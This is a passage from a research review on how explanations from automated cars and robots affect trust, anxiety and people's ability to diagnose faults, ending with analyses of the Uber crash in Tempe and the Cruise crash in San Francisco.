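*Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), a Toyota Research Institute study, tested whether explanations from an AI coach could make people drive better. In a full-motion simulator, 41 licensed drivers with no racing experience drove a race track, watched the coach drive four laps, and then drove again. Three of the four groups received explanations during two of the coach's laps. "What" explanations gave the best position on the track, and "why" explanations gave the reason for it, such as keeping momentum through the next turn.

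| Explanation | Position on the track, compared with no explanation | Top speed and acceleration, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken "what" | Better | Improved less |
| Spoken "what" and "why" | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Line projected on the track, spoken "why" | Better | No significant difference |

The two groups that did better moved about 0.3 metres closer to the ideal line relative to the group without explanations. People who received everything in speech described the amount as overwhelming, and they had to turn phrases such as "the left edge of the track" into an exact position. The group with the projected line had no such complaints. Its workload ratings were the lowest, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With 10 or 11 people in each group, only large differences would have reached significance.

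Trust in the coach and in automated vehicles in general rose after the session, but it did not rise significantly more in any explanation group than in the group without explanations. Watching a car drive well may have been enough to raise trust. Without the group that received no explanations, researchers could have credited the explanations with the whole increase.

People who trusted the coach most improved their position more than those who trusted it least. Their trust was an advantage because the coach's driving and instructions were always correct, as Kaufman's dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), points out. With a faulty coach, the same trust could have taught people mistakes. The experiment also concerns learning rather than supervision, since nobody had to monitor the car or take over from it while listening.

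### Explaining before or after a manoeuvre

A passenger in a Level 4 car, which drives itself without human help in the conditions it was designed for, has no such task. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 people on four simulated rides in such a car. Each ride lasted six to eight minutes and included three unexpected events, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road. One ride had no explanations. On another, an explanation came seven seconds before the car acted, and on a third it came within a second afterwards. On the fourth, the car's voice system described the planned action and asked for approval.

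Participants rated their trust higher when the car explained its action beforehand than in any of the other three conditions. When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for explanations given before and after the action, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either, and participants considered that version less intelligent than the one that only announced its plan. However, when they ranked the four rides by trust, they placed these two versions about equally high.

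Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between rides. Both were low, with workload averaging 3.5 on a scale up to 20 and anxiety 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so explanations had little room to reduce them. The events may also have influenced the results, because the paper lists a different set of three for each condition. For example, the "after" ride included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the "before" ride did not.

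Du and colleagues consider their result consistent with earlier experiments on cars that still needed a driver. In several of those experiments, explanations given in advance raised trust or acceptance. The exception was an experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which people heard the reason after the car had asked them to take over. They felt they understood the request better but didn't trust the car more.

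A car can give seven seconds' notice only of manoeuvres that can wait. At 50 kilometres per hour, it travels almost 100 metres in that time, so if it brakes for a child who runs into the road, the explanation would have to come afterwards.

### What kind of reason

In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues start from the needs of developers and regulators, who have to assess what a car detected, did and might do. They tested 101 people with different types of explanation, each answering a different question about the car's behaviour. *Why Not Explain?*, which is by an overlapping team and probably describes the same participants, reports that explanations naming a cause helped people understand and assess driving events but did not directly increase their trust.

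This result is good for accountability because someone judging a car's conduct needs to understand the event, whether or not they like the car. A study that measured only trust would have missed this benefit. But people can fully understand a causal explanation that is false, so the experiment does not show whether an explanation that helps people assess an event would also lead them to its true cause.

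### Wrong explanations of correct driving

For *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people watched short videos of simulated driving online. The scenes ranged from passing a cyclist to avoiding a car that had run a red light. Each participant watched nine scenes in three versions, with identical driving and different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for instance, the three explanations were:

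- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, except in the last row, where participants chose between relying on the car and driving themselves.

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
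| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences were highly significant. Confidence in the driving fell even though the driving never changed. When an explanation misstated the action, confidence fell by about another half point if the stated action would have led to an accident, but this had no significant additional effect on whether people would rely on the car.

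A wrong reason reduced participants' comfort less in scenes they considered riskier, but more in scenes they considered harder to drive. These effects are difficult to separate because ratings of risk and difficulty usually rose together. If the finding about risk holds, people react least to a wrong reason in the scenes where an accident would be worst.

The errors were probably easier to notice because people saw the same scene three times and were watching for the explanation, which was wrong in two of the three videos. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, cited by Kaufman and colleagues, non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. Traffic is easier to check than most subjects because anyone looking at the road can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but a passenger reading a book would not be able to check the explanation this way.

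### Vague explanations and visible errors

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested how many errors in explanations passengers tolerate, and whether vague wording hides them. Thirty-nine people in virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes each in a simulated driverless car. On one ride, the explanations used general terms, such as "traffic sign" for a red light and "vehicle" for a cyclist. On the other two, the explanations were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. Some errors were minor, such as calling a car a van, but in one case the voice said the car was moving because the traffic light was off, when the light was green.

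The researchers made sure that no error affected the driving. Participants rated their feelings after each ride on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Vague explanations | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the ride with one error in 22 or the ride with vague explanations. They also felt less safe with many errors than with one, but they did not feel less safe with one error than with vague explanations. Their wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors, and they could not act on it because their controls were disabled.

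Vague explanations did not make people feel safer than specific ones that were nearly always right. The vague ones would also have sounded much the same whether the car had misidentified one object or a dozen, so passengers could not have used them to adjust their trust to the car's performance. A developer who wanted to keep passengers calm could use vague wording to hide that the car's object detector was failing.

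Omeiza and colleagues also recorded eye movements as a possible sign of anxiety that doesn't depend on a questionnaire. They compared each passenger's gaze with that of a researcher who had taken the same rides, and found no significant link with reported anxiety.

### Whether people were right to lose confidence

The drop in confidence in both experiments may have been reasonable, although it looks like miscalibration because the car drove correctly every time. The participants could not know that it would continue to do so. If a car's system reports a green light as switched off, a passenger may reasonably conclude that the car cannot detect traffic lights properly and will eventually run a red one. The car in the experiment was safe only because the researchers had kept the errors from affecting its driving.

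In a real car, the right reaction to a wrong explanation depends on how closely the text and the driving are connected. In many modular systems, the planner works from the same list of objects that a display would show, so a wrong label is a serious warning. In the vision-language-action models whose reasoning researchers have edited, the text had little influence on the path, so the path might be sound even when the text is wrong. Yu and colleagues' recordings of Alpamayo-1.5 suggest a weak connection: 8 of the 50 plans with a faulty reason were unsafe (16%), compared with 9 of the 100 with an acceptable one (9%). With so few unsafe plans, the difference could be due to chance.

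A driver who takes over whenever the car gives a wrong reason would usually interrupt safe driving, and a sudden, unnecessary takeover can itself cause an accident. In the video study, 63.5% of participants already said they would rather drive than rely on the car, and wrong explanations raised that share to as much as 84%.

The opposite case, in which the explanation sounds right but the car is about to fail, is more dangerous. For example, a driver might hear "slowing for the cyclist ahead", see the cyclist and relax, but the car doesn't slow enough. None of these experiments included this case. Researchers could test it safely in a simulator by combining correct and failing automation with accurate, wrong and missing explanations, and counting how often drivers miss a failure or take over unnecessarily.

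### From the simulator to the road

Simulators let researchers show every participant the same near miss, but nobody in a simulator fears being hurt. In the video study, people could not feel the car brake. Field studies avoid these problems. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, took 144 people through real traffic in automated vehicles. They recorded brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, video and voice to infer passengers' emotions rather than to compare explanations. They criticise earlier research for relying on surveys and simulators, recruiting too many technology enthusiasts, and studying drivers more than passengers.

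The experiments on explanations are also limited by their young participants. Koo and colleagues tested students under 28, the participants in Du and colleagues' study averaged 27, and those in the video study averaged about 24. Older drivers may need more time to understand a message and act on it.

Sighted participants in the video study could catch a wrong explanation by looking at the road, but passengers who cannot see the road have few ways to check whether a fluent explanation is true. In interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people described relying on others as a familiar part of getting around, but their trust had limits and depended on timely explanations and consistent behaviour.

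Researchers also wrote or edited the explanations in the main driving experiments. In the virtual-reality study, a program generated the explanations, and researchers then edited them to set their wording, timing and errors. The program was a separate, simpler model that predicted the car's actions, so even unedited explanations might not have been faithful to how the car made its decisions.

Scripted errors are more clear-cut than those of a language model, which may describe a real vehicle but place it in the wrong lane. The frequency of scripted errors may also differ from a real system's. In scenes chosen for variety, Yu and colleagues' annotators rejected a third of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons. That rate falls between the two that Omeiza and colleagues tested, so their experiment gives little idea of how passengers would react to a model like Alpamayo-1.5.

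Short sessions also limit these experiments. Participants spent minutes with each system, while a car owner might hear correct explanations for months before the first serious failure. By then the owner may have stopped listening, or may trust the voice too much to notice a wrong explanation. A half-hour experimental drive cannot show which would happen.

### Better supervision or unwarranted trust

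The case for explanations is strongest in cars that need a driver ready to take over. A driver who knows that the car is braking for an obstacle can look for it, steer around it and prepare for what follows. Koo and colleagues' road-edge result provides some support for this argument, though it comes from one measure in one simulator. Experiments with displays of the car's uncertainty also support it. Omeiza and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Kunze and colleagues in which such a display, placed at the edge of the driver's vision, reduced workload and improved takeover performance. Du and colleagues cite two studies in which similar information improved drivers' situation awareness and knowledge of the car's limitations.

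These displays show the driver when to pay attention, which a reason for the current manoeuvre may not do. "Slowing for the van" sounds equally reassuring whether the detector's confidence in the van is high or low. The reasoning traces of current driving models don't obviously convey this uncertainty either, since Alpamayo-R1's still sounded confident when the images were ruined. A display that warned of poor visibility might help a driver more than a well-written reason.

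Critics of explanations point out that they take up the driver's attention. A car on a motorway travels about 90 metres during a three-second spoken sentence. The racing drivers who were told everything aloud felt overloaded even though they were only watching. Shorter messages reduce the load, but if they leave out the reason, they may affect drivers the way "Car is braking" affected the Stanford students.

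The other objection is that an explanation can raise trust even if it contains no information. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which only look like explanations, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues describe the wider evidence as conflicting, since explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI in some studies and increased it in others. Higher trust is therefore poor evidence of safety in a car that the driver must supervise. A developer would need to show that drivers notice more failures with explanations and don't make more unnecessary takeovers.

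Passengers in a driverless car can do little about its mistakes, even if they know exactly how far to trust it. They might press a stop button, call the operator or refuse to ride again, but they cannot steer around a pedestrian the car has failed to detect. Explanations may still make the ride more comfortable and help people decide whether to use the service. Any effect on safety would depend more on people outside the car, such as a remote operator who can intervene or an engineer who uses recorded explanations to find faults.

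## Experiments with people who work with robots

Unlike a passenger in a driverless car, a person next to a robot can often correct its mistakes. If a household robot stops at the table without picking up the milk, its owner can push the milk closer, clear the objects around it or restart the robot. An explanation is useful here if it helps the owner choose the right fix, and researchers can count how often it does.

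### How robots explain themselves

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviews 32 papers on robots and robot-like virtual characters that explain their behaviour. Twelve used written text, ten used movement, six used images on a screen and five used speech. A few used other signals. Baraka and colleagues, for instance, asked online participants to suggest LED light patterns that would show what a robot was doing, then tested the patterns on a screen and with the physical robot.

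A robot's movement can explain its goal while the robot is pursuing it. Suppose an arm reaches for one of two mugs side by side. On the shortest path, the gripper heads for the gap between them until late in the movement, so an onlooker can't tell which mug it will take. If the gripper swings towards the left-hand mug early on, the onlooker can tell it will take that one. Roboticists call such movement legible. Unlike a verbal explanation, a legible movement can't contradict the robot's action, because it is the action. But it shows only what the robot is about to do, not why.

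A robot that plans its route can give a reason by comparing each move with the alternatives. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, did this for a robot that crosses a map made of squares. For every move a from a square s, their program computes

value(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · d(s′), summed over all squares s′ where the robot might end up

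where P is the probability of ending up on s′, and d(s′) is the distance the robot can then expect to travel to its destination. In their example, a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, 6.67 squares from the destination. Moving east leads to a square 5.56 from the destination, and moving south to one 10.00 away:

east: 0.9 × 5.56 + 0.1 × 6.67 ≈ 5.67

south: 0.9 × 10.00 + 0.1 × 6.67 ≈ 9.67

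The choice makes a difference of 4 squares, so the program explains it: "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." It can also cite flexibility, since going east leaves four later options open, compared with two for going south. The program gives no explanation for squares where every move is equally good.

One hundred online participants rated seven versions of these explanations on three maps. They reported understanding a move better when it came with a reason. The shortest-route reason also raised their trust that the explanation was correct, while the flexibility reason hardly did. Explaining only the important squares saved time but lowered ratings of understanding compared with a description of the whole route. The study collected only opinions and did not test whether participants could predict the robot's next move. The statistical tests seem to treat the 2,100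 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them, so the results are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

Other robots explain themselves through their beliefs and goals. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) uses a type of program that stores a library of plans, each with a trigger, conditions and steps. The robot adopts a plan when the trigger occurs and the robot's current beliefs meet the conditions. If its owner asks it to load the cups into the dishwasher and it first goes to the dishwasher without the cups, it can explain that it is unable to open the dishwasher while holding something. This explanation comes from the conditions that selected the plan, so it is faithful, though it may still be false. If the dishwasher is already open, the explanation reveals that the robot wrongly believes it is closed,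 so the owner knows what to correct.

Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that faithfulness is easier to achieve in planning programs like these, because the explanation can use the planner's own symbols and costs. Robots increasingly rely on neural networks to recognise objects and understand instructions, and researchers have to test faithfulness separately for those parts.

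### What a shared task changes

In their review, Wallkötter and colleagues found more studies in which participants watched a robot than studies in which they worked with one. Observers can give an explanation their full attention, but someone assembling furniture with a robot arm may be looking for a screw when the arm explains why it has paused. Observation studies may therefore overstate how much of an explanation a busy worker would take in. The reviewers consider tests during a real interaction the best way to determine whether an explanation is useful.

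Researchers also have to evaluate when a robot gives its explanations. A user checking an image classifier can press a button to ask for a reason, but a worker busy with another task may not notice that they need one. The robot may have to explain without being asked, but doing so too often is distracting. To find the right moments, researchers can have people describe their thoughts while watching a recording of their own session. In a collaborative cooking game, two annotators used such descriptions to mark where players had been confused or the computer-controlled partner had made an error.

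A shared task also gives researchers results they can measure, such as completed steps, prevented errors and time taken. Explanations can improve some of these results and worsen others. If a warehouse robot prompts a worker to confirm each unusual move, the pair will probably work more slowly but make fewer mistakes. A researcher who measured only speed would conclude that the explanations had failed.

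### Which measures researchers choose

Trust is the effect that researchers measure most, usually with a questionnaire, according to both reviews. Wallkötter and colleagues sorted their papers by outcome, and some papers appear in more than one row:

| Effect of explanations on | Positive | No significant difference | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Avoiding mistakes | 10 | 1 | 3 |
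| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Seven of the 32 papers tested efficiency statistically. The reviewers report that about half of these found teams were more efficient with explanations and half found no difference. They suggest that explanations may prevent mistakes but take about as much time as they save, because the robot has to present the information and the person has to absorb it.

The results on mistakes look better, and they matter more for safety. However, no paper reported that explanations made any of the three outcomes worse. That is surprising across such varied experiments, because an explanation can easily distract or mislead someone. Researchers may be less likely to publish negative effects. The mistakes also varied widely, and many had nothing to do with injury. In several experiments, success meant correctly guessing what the robot intended.

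### Finding the fault and the fix

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured an outcome closer to safety: whether people with no robotics training could work out why a robot had stopped and how to get it going again.

The robot, a simulated Fetch with wheels and one arm, had to carry an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The researchers made it fail in six ways, each with exactly one remedy. For example, the object could be missing, hidden behind something, out of reach or too close to other objects. Some failures were visible in the scene, while others, such as a controller fault, were not.

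The participants were online workers. They first watched three successful runs, then diagnosed six failures without any explanation, which showed how well each person did unaided. After that they diagnosed twelve more. One group again received no explanation, and the other four received sentences that the researchers had written:

| What the explanation contained | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
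| The failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| The failed action and its context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| The failed action and the last successful one | The robot scanned the objects here but could not find the right one. |
| All three | The robot scanned the objects here but could not find the right one because it is hidden from view. |

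Das and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a person's "hidden" answers that were right, and recall is the share of hidden objects they identified. Someone who answers "hidden" four times and is right twice, when only two objects were hidden, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Each participant's result was their improvement in F1 compared with the six unaided failures.

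The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who had diagnosed everything correctly without help, assuming they weren't novices. This left 13 to 15 people in each group. People whose explanations included the context improved more than people who received no explanation, both at finding the fault (p = 0.001) and at choosing the fix (p = 0.007). They also improved more at finding the fault than people whose explanations left out the context (p = 0.014). Mentioning the last successful action also helped, compared with no explanation. The full explanation's advantage over no explanation was clearest when the fault was invisible.

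The first experiment used scripted sentences, but a working robot would have to produce its own. Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the full version from the robot's data, such as its distance from the object and the status of each action. They trained it on 60 simulated runs in the kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office. Averaged over ten trained networks, it produced exactly the right sentence for 82% of the failures. It often confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others.

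In the second experiment, another 41 online novices diagnosed the office failures with generated explanations, scripted ones or none, again with 12 to 15 people per group. Novices given generated explanations were better at finding the fault than those given none (p = 0.0005). Scripted explanations improved the choice of fix compared with no explanation (p = 0.038), but the improvement with generated ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Generated and scripted explanations did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.97 for both).

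The experiment by Das and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that the generated explanations were just as effective as the scripted ones. With about 14 people in each group, it would usually detect only a very large difference, of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The researchers also chose the best of their ten networks by its performance on the same 12 office runs that they then showed to participants. The network would probably make more mistakes in a new office.

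Choosing the fix is a better test of an explanation's usefulness than finding the fault. Telling participants that the object is hidden from view practically gives them the answer to the question about the cause, so that score partly measures whether they read the sentence. To choose the fix, they also have to work out what to do about the fault. The evidence for the generated explanations was weaker on this measure, although it is the one an employer would care about when a robot stops.

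### Explanations that make a robot seem lively

*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) measured people's impressions of a robot instead. In online videos, two simulated child-sized robots played Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, a game in which nine small boards make up a large one. Ninety-two participants watched short extracts from three games and bet on the winner of each. For about a third of the participants, both robots only announced their moves. For the rest, one robot also gave reasons, such as having blocked its opponent on a small board.

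Participants rated the robots that gave reasons as more human-like and more lively, but not as significantly more competent, intelligent or safe. Average liveliness scores were 15.7 and 15.3 for the robots that gave reasons, compared with 12.1 and 12.4 for two of the robots that gave none. Participants bet on the explaining robot in 90 of 183 cases (49%). Colour or voice may have mattered more, since participants placed 57 of 93 bets on the red robot when neither robot gave reasons.

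Ambsdorf and colleagues had hoped that explanations would make the robot seem more competent. The explanations didn't have that effect, and the participants were right, because both robots chose their moves with the same trained network and the one that explained its moves was no better at the game. Its explanations came from a separate program, which compared the board and the chosen move with 12 hand-written rules and picked a justification that fitted. If these explanations had made the robot seem more competent, they would have raised trust without giving people any evidence that it deserved more.

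The safety rating also has little to do with physical safety. Participants watched a video of a simulated robot playing a board game, so they had no physical hazard to judge. Even for a real robot, a rating of how safe people feel would not measure how often the robot hits someone.

Edmonds and colleagues (2019) found that, even within a single robot, the explanations that best raised people's trust were not necessarily based on the parts of the software that contributed most to doing the task well. A developer who chose explanations by their effect on trust might therefore leave out the information that mattered most for the robot's success.

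### When people want an explanation

People seem to want explanations mainly when a robot surprises them. Wang and colleagues described kitchen scenes to 33 students and researchers, such as the one in which the robot goes to the dishwasher without the cups. The participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and stated whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3:

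odds = 0.22 · 3.3^surprise

By this formula, about 42% of people who are not at all surprised would want an explanation, as would 71% of those who rate their surprise at 2 points and 99% of those who are extremely surprised. These estimates are rough because they rest on 120 answers from 33 people, all about scenes that Wang and colleagues wrote to be unexpected.

Participants also rated how useful different explanations would be, on a scale from 1 to 5:

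| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The conditions that led to the action | 4.38 |
| Those conditions and an unnecessary further step | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

This agrees with the experiment on failures, where context helped much more than naming the failed action. The agreement is more convincing because one study measured opinions and the other measured correct diagnoses.

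Wang and colleagues used their findings to design a rule for when a robot should explain an action. The robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect to follow each action, and explains any action that is not on the list. It then adds that action to the list, so it does not explain the same sequence twice. This avoids annoying people, but it could hide a fault. Suppose the robot goes to the dishwasher first because its hands will be full later, and explains this. If a sensor error makes it do the same thing the next day, it gives no explanation because the sequence is already on the list. A robot doing hazardous work would need a rule that considers the reason for an action as well as the action itself.

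A small pilot survey, *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (Taschdjian, 2020), found that people preferred explanations in text. The survey described a hypothetical laundry robot that had folded a shirt inside out, and people chose a written explanation over an icon or a chart in 62 of the 122 recorded choices. It covered one trivial mistake and measured only preference, so it is weak evidence of what would help in an emergency.

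### What people ask

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the four researchers who wrote the survey of evaluation methods, collected questions that people would ask a household robot. The 100 online participants watched videos of real robots doing housework and read short reports of a robot's day. Some of the videos came from developers of current vision-language-action (VLA) models, including Google and Physical Intelligence. The participants wrote 1,893 usable questions and rated how important it was that a robot could answer each one.

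| Type of question | Share of all questions | Importance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential problems ("What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?") | 6.1% | 4.01 |
| Reasons ("Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?") | 9.8% | 3.58 |
| The robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | 3.53 |

The most common questions were about details of the task (21.4%), such as which ingredients the robot had put in a salad, followed by questions about the robot's abilities (12.6%). Researchers have concentrated on why-questions, but participants rated these less important than every other type except questions about the robot's mental state.

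The scenes may partly account for this, since the videos showed robots doing everyday tasks and only a few of the written reports mentioned a failure, such as a broken plate. If people want reasons mainly after a surprise, they had little occasion to ask why here. A worker whose robot has just dropped a crate would probably care more about the reason.

Asking about potential problems is closer to how safety engineers work. For example, asking what the robot does if it drops something resembles the search for triggering conditions in a hazard analysis. Participants with more experience of robots asked such questions more often, while novices more often asked what the robot had done and what state the house was in. Only 24 of the 100 participants counted as experienced, based on their own ratings, and just four had ever programmed a robot.

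Questions about potential problems are also hard to answer truthfully. A robot that kept a record can look up what it put in the salad, but it has no record of an accident that hasn't happened. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model may invent an answer if it lacks access to the robot's logs and information about its real abilities. For a VLA, even a full log would not show what the robot would do if a child ran into the kitchen. The developers would have to test that situation and give the robot the results to quote.

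### From online volunteers to operators

Das, Ambsdorf, Chen, Wang, Taschdjian, Wachowiak and their colleagues ran these studies online. No participant handled a physical robot or faced a real hazard, and none of the studies set out to recruit trained operators. Das and colleagues excluded the people who were best at diagnosing faults. Wallkötter and colleagues' review does include experiments with physical robots, among them one on assembling furniture together. The reviewers find clear evidence that explanations build trust in virtual characters and some evidence that they do so in physical robots. Gebellí and colleagues worked with nurses in a hospital's geriatric unit to find out what a robot there should explain, but their design study did not test whether explanations prevented errors.

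An online study can still show whether a sentence is clear, and Ambsdorf and colleagues cite research in which video studies generally gave results similar to live ones. But testing whether a worker hears the sentence over a conveyor belt, or reaches into the arm's workspace before the arm has stopped, requires a live study. Trained operators may also need different information. They might already know from an error code that the object is out of reach, and want to know why the robot placed it there.

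Even so, fault diagnosis is the most useful of these outcomes for a safety case. A developer could claim that operators who receive the robot's explanation choose the right remedy in a stated share of failures, and compare this with the share without it. Ratings of likeability, liveliness and general trust don't support such a claim, because a robot can score highly on all of them and still injure someone.

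The claim would also have to cover explanations that are wrong. Suppose operators diagnose 50 of 100 failures correctly without help, and the robot's explanation is correct for 82. If the operators always follow it, they get 82 right. But if they would have diagnosed half of the other 18 correctly by themselves, the explanations have caused nine new mistakes. Some of these could be dangerous, for instance if the robot reports that an object is out of reach when the real problem is a faulty controller, and the operator leans in to move the object. Das and colleagues report average scores and don't separate the cases in which the generated explanation was wrong. A developer would need separate results for those cases, along with a record of any remedy that would have put the operator in danger.

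## Explanations after crashes and incidents

Investigators can't repeat a crash and have to work from whatever the vehicle recorded, whereas an operator who misreads why a robot has stopped can usually try another remedy. Three American cases show what has served as an explanation in practice: a fatal crash in Tempe in 2018, a collision in San Francisco in 2023, and a series of incidents from 2025 onwards in which driverless cars passed stopped school buses.

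### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

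Uber gave the investigators the data its system had recorded during the car's 39 minutes on public roads and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. The investigators used the sensor output to build a timeline of how the software had labelled the woman and where it had expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
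| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used the labels to predict how objects would move. It assigned most objects a typical goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and combined that goal with the object's previously tracked positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman was walking towards the car's lane, but each time her label changed, the software discarded the positions that showed she was moving.

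The report's figures also allow a rough estimate of when the system lost its chance to stop. Its software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let the braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. From 20 metres per second, roughly the car's speed, the stopping distance is:

while braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 ≈ 25.7 m, which leaves a speed of 15.1 m/s

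at full strength: 15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 m

The total is 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel. At 2.1 seconds before impact, the latest log entry was for a bicycle moving along the next lane, which did not require the software to brake.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, a little over 20 metres from the woman. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The police estimated that the car itself could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Immediate full braking would therefore at least have made the impact much slower. The log points to faults in how the software predicted her path and in how Uber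 had designed its emergency response.

### What the Tempe log leaves unexplained

The logged labels faithfully explained part of the decision, because the next stage of the software used them to predict the woman's path. A wrong label could therefore directly cause a wrong prediction.

The log is much less informative about the labels themselves. According to the NTSB, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not account for jaywalkers and she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But according to the same report, the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it continually classified as a pedestrian. The failure to account for jaywalkers explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong label. To find out why the label kept changing, engineers could rerun the classifier on the recording with the bicycle's laser points deleted, or with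 the same points moved to a crosswalk.

The investigators could check only some of Uber's data independently. Volvo's control modules had recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and the vehicle's motion in those records, including its speed, matched Uber's data. The modules did not record the labels Uber's software gave to objects, so investigators could not use them to confirm that the software had classified the woman as a bicycle.

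Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so Volvo also simulated what that braking would have done. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at under 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. This counterfactual evidence supports the NTSB's finding that switching the system off removed a layer of protection. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

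The NTSB determined that the crash happened because the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. It did not include the software's decision in the official probable cause. Video from inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and she looked back up only about a second before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. A full explanation of the crash had to cover why nobody corrected the software's decision, as well as the decision itself.

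### Cruise and the part of the crash that regulators didn't see

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the system had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided. When the Cruise car then hit the pedestrian, the system classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*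 adds that the system failed to detect where the pedestrian was and misjudged its own position.

As in the Tempe explanation, a wrong intermediate result led to a harmful action through a rule the engineers had written. The rule makes the link between that result and the action easy to test, because an engineer can replace "side collision" with "frontal collision" in a replay and see whether the car stops. Outsiders have limited means of finding out why the system misjudged the impact. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published reports, notes that the 86-page technical analysis is redacted.

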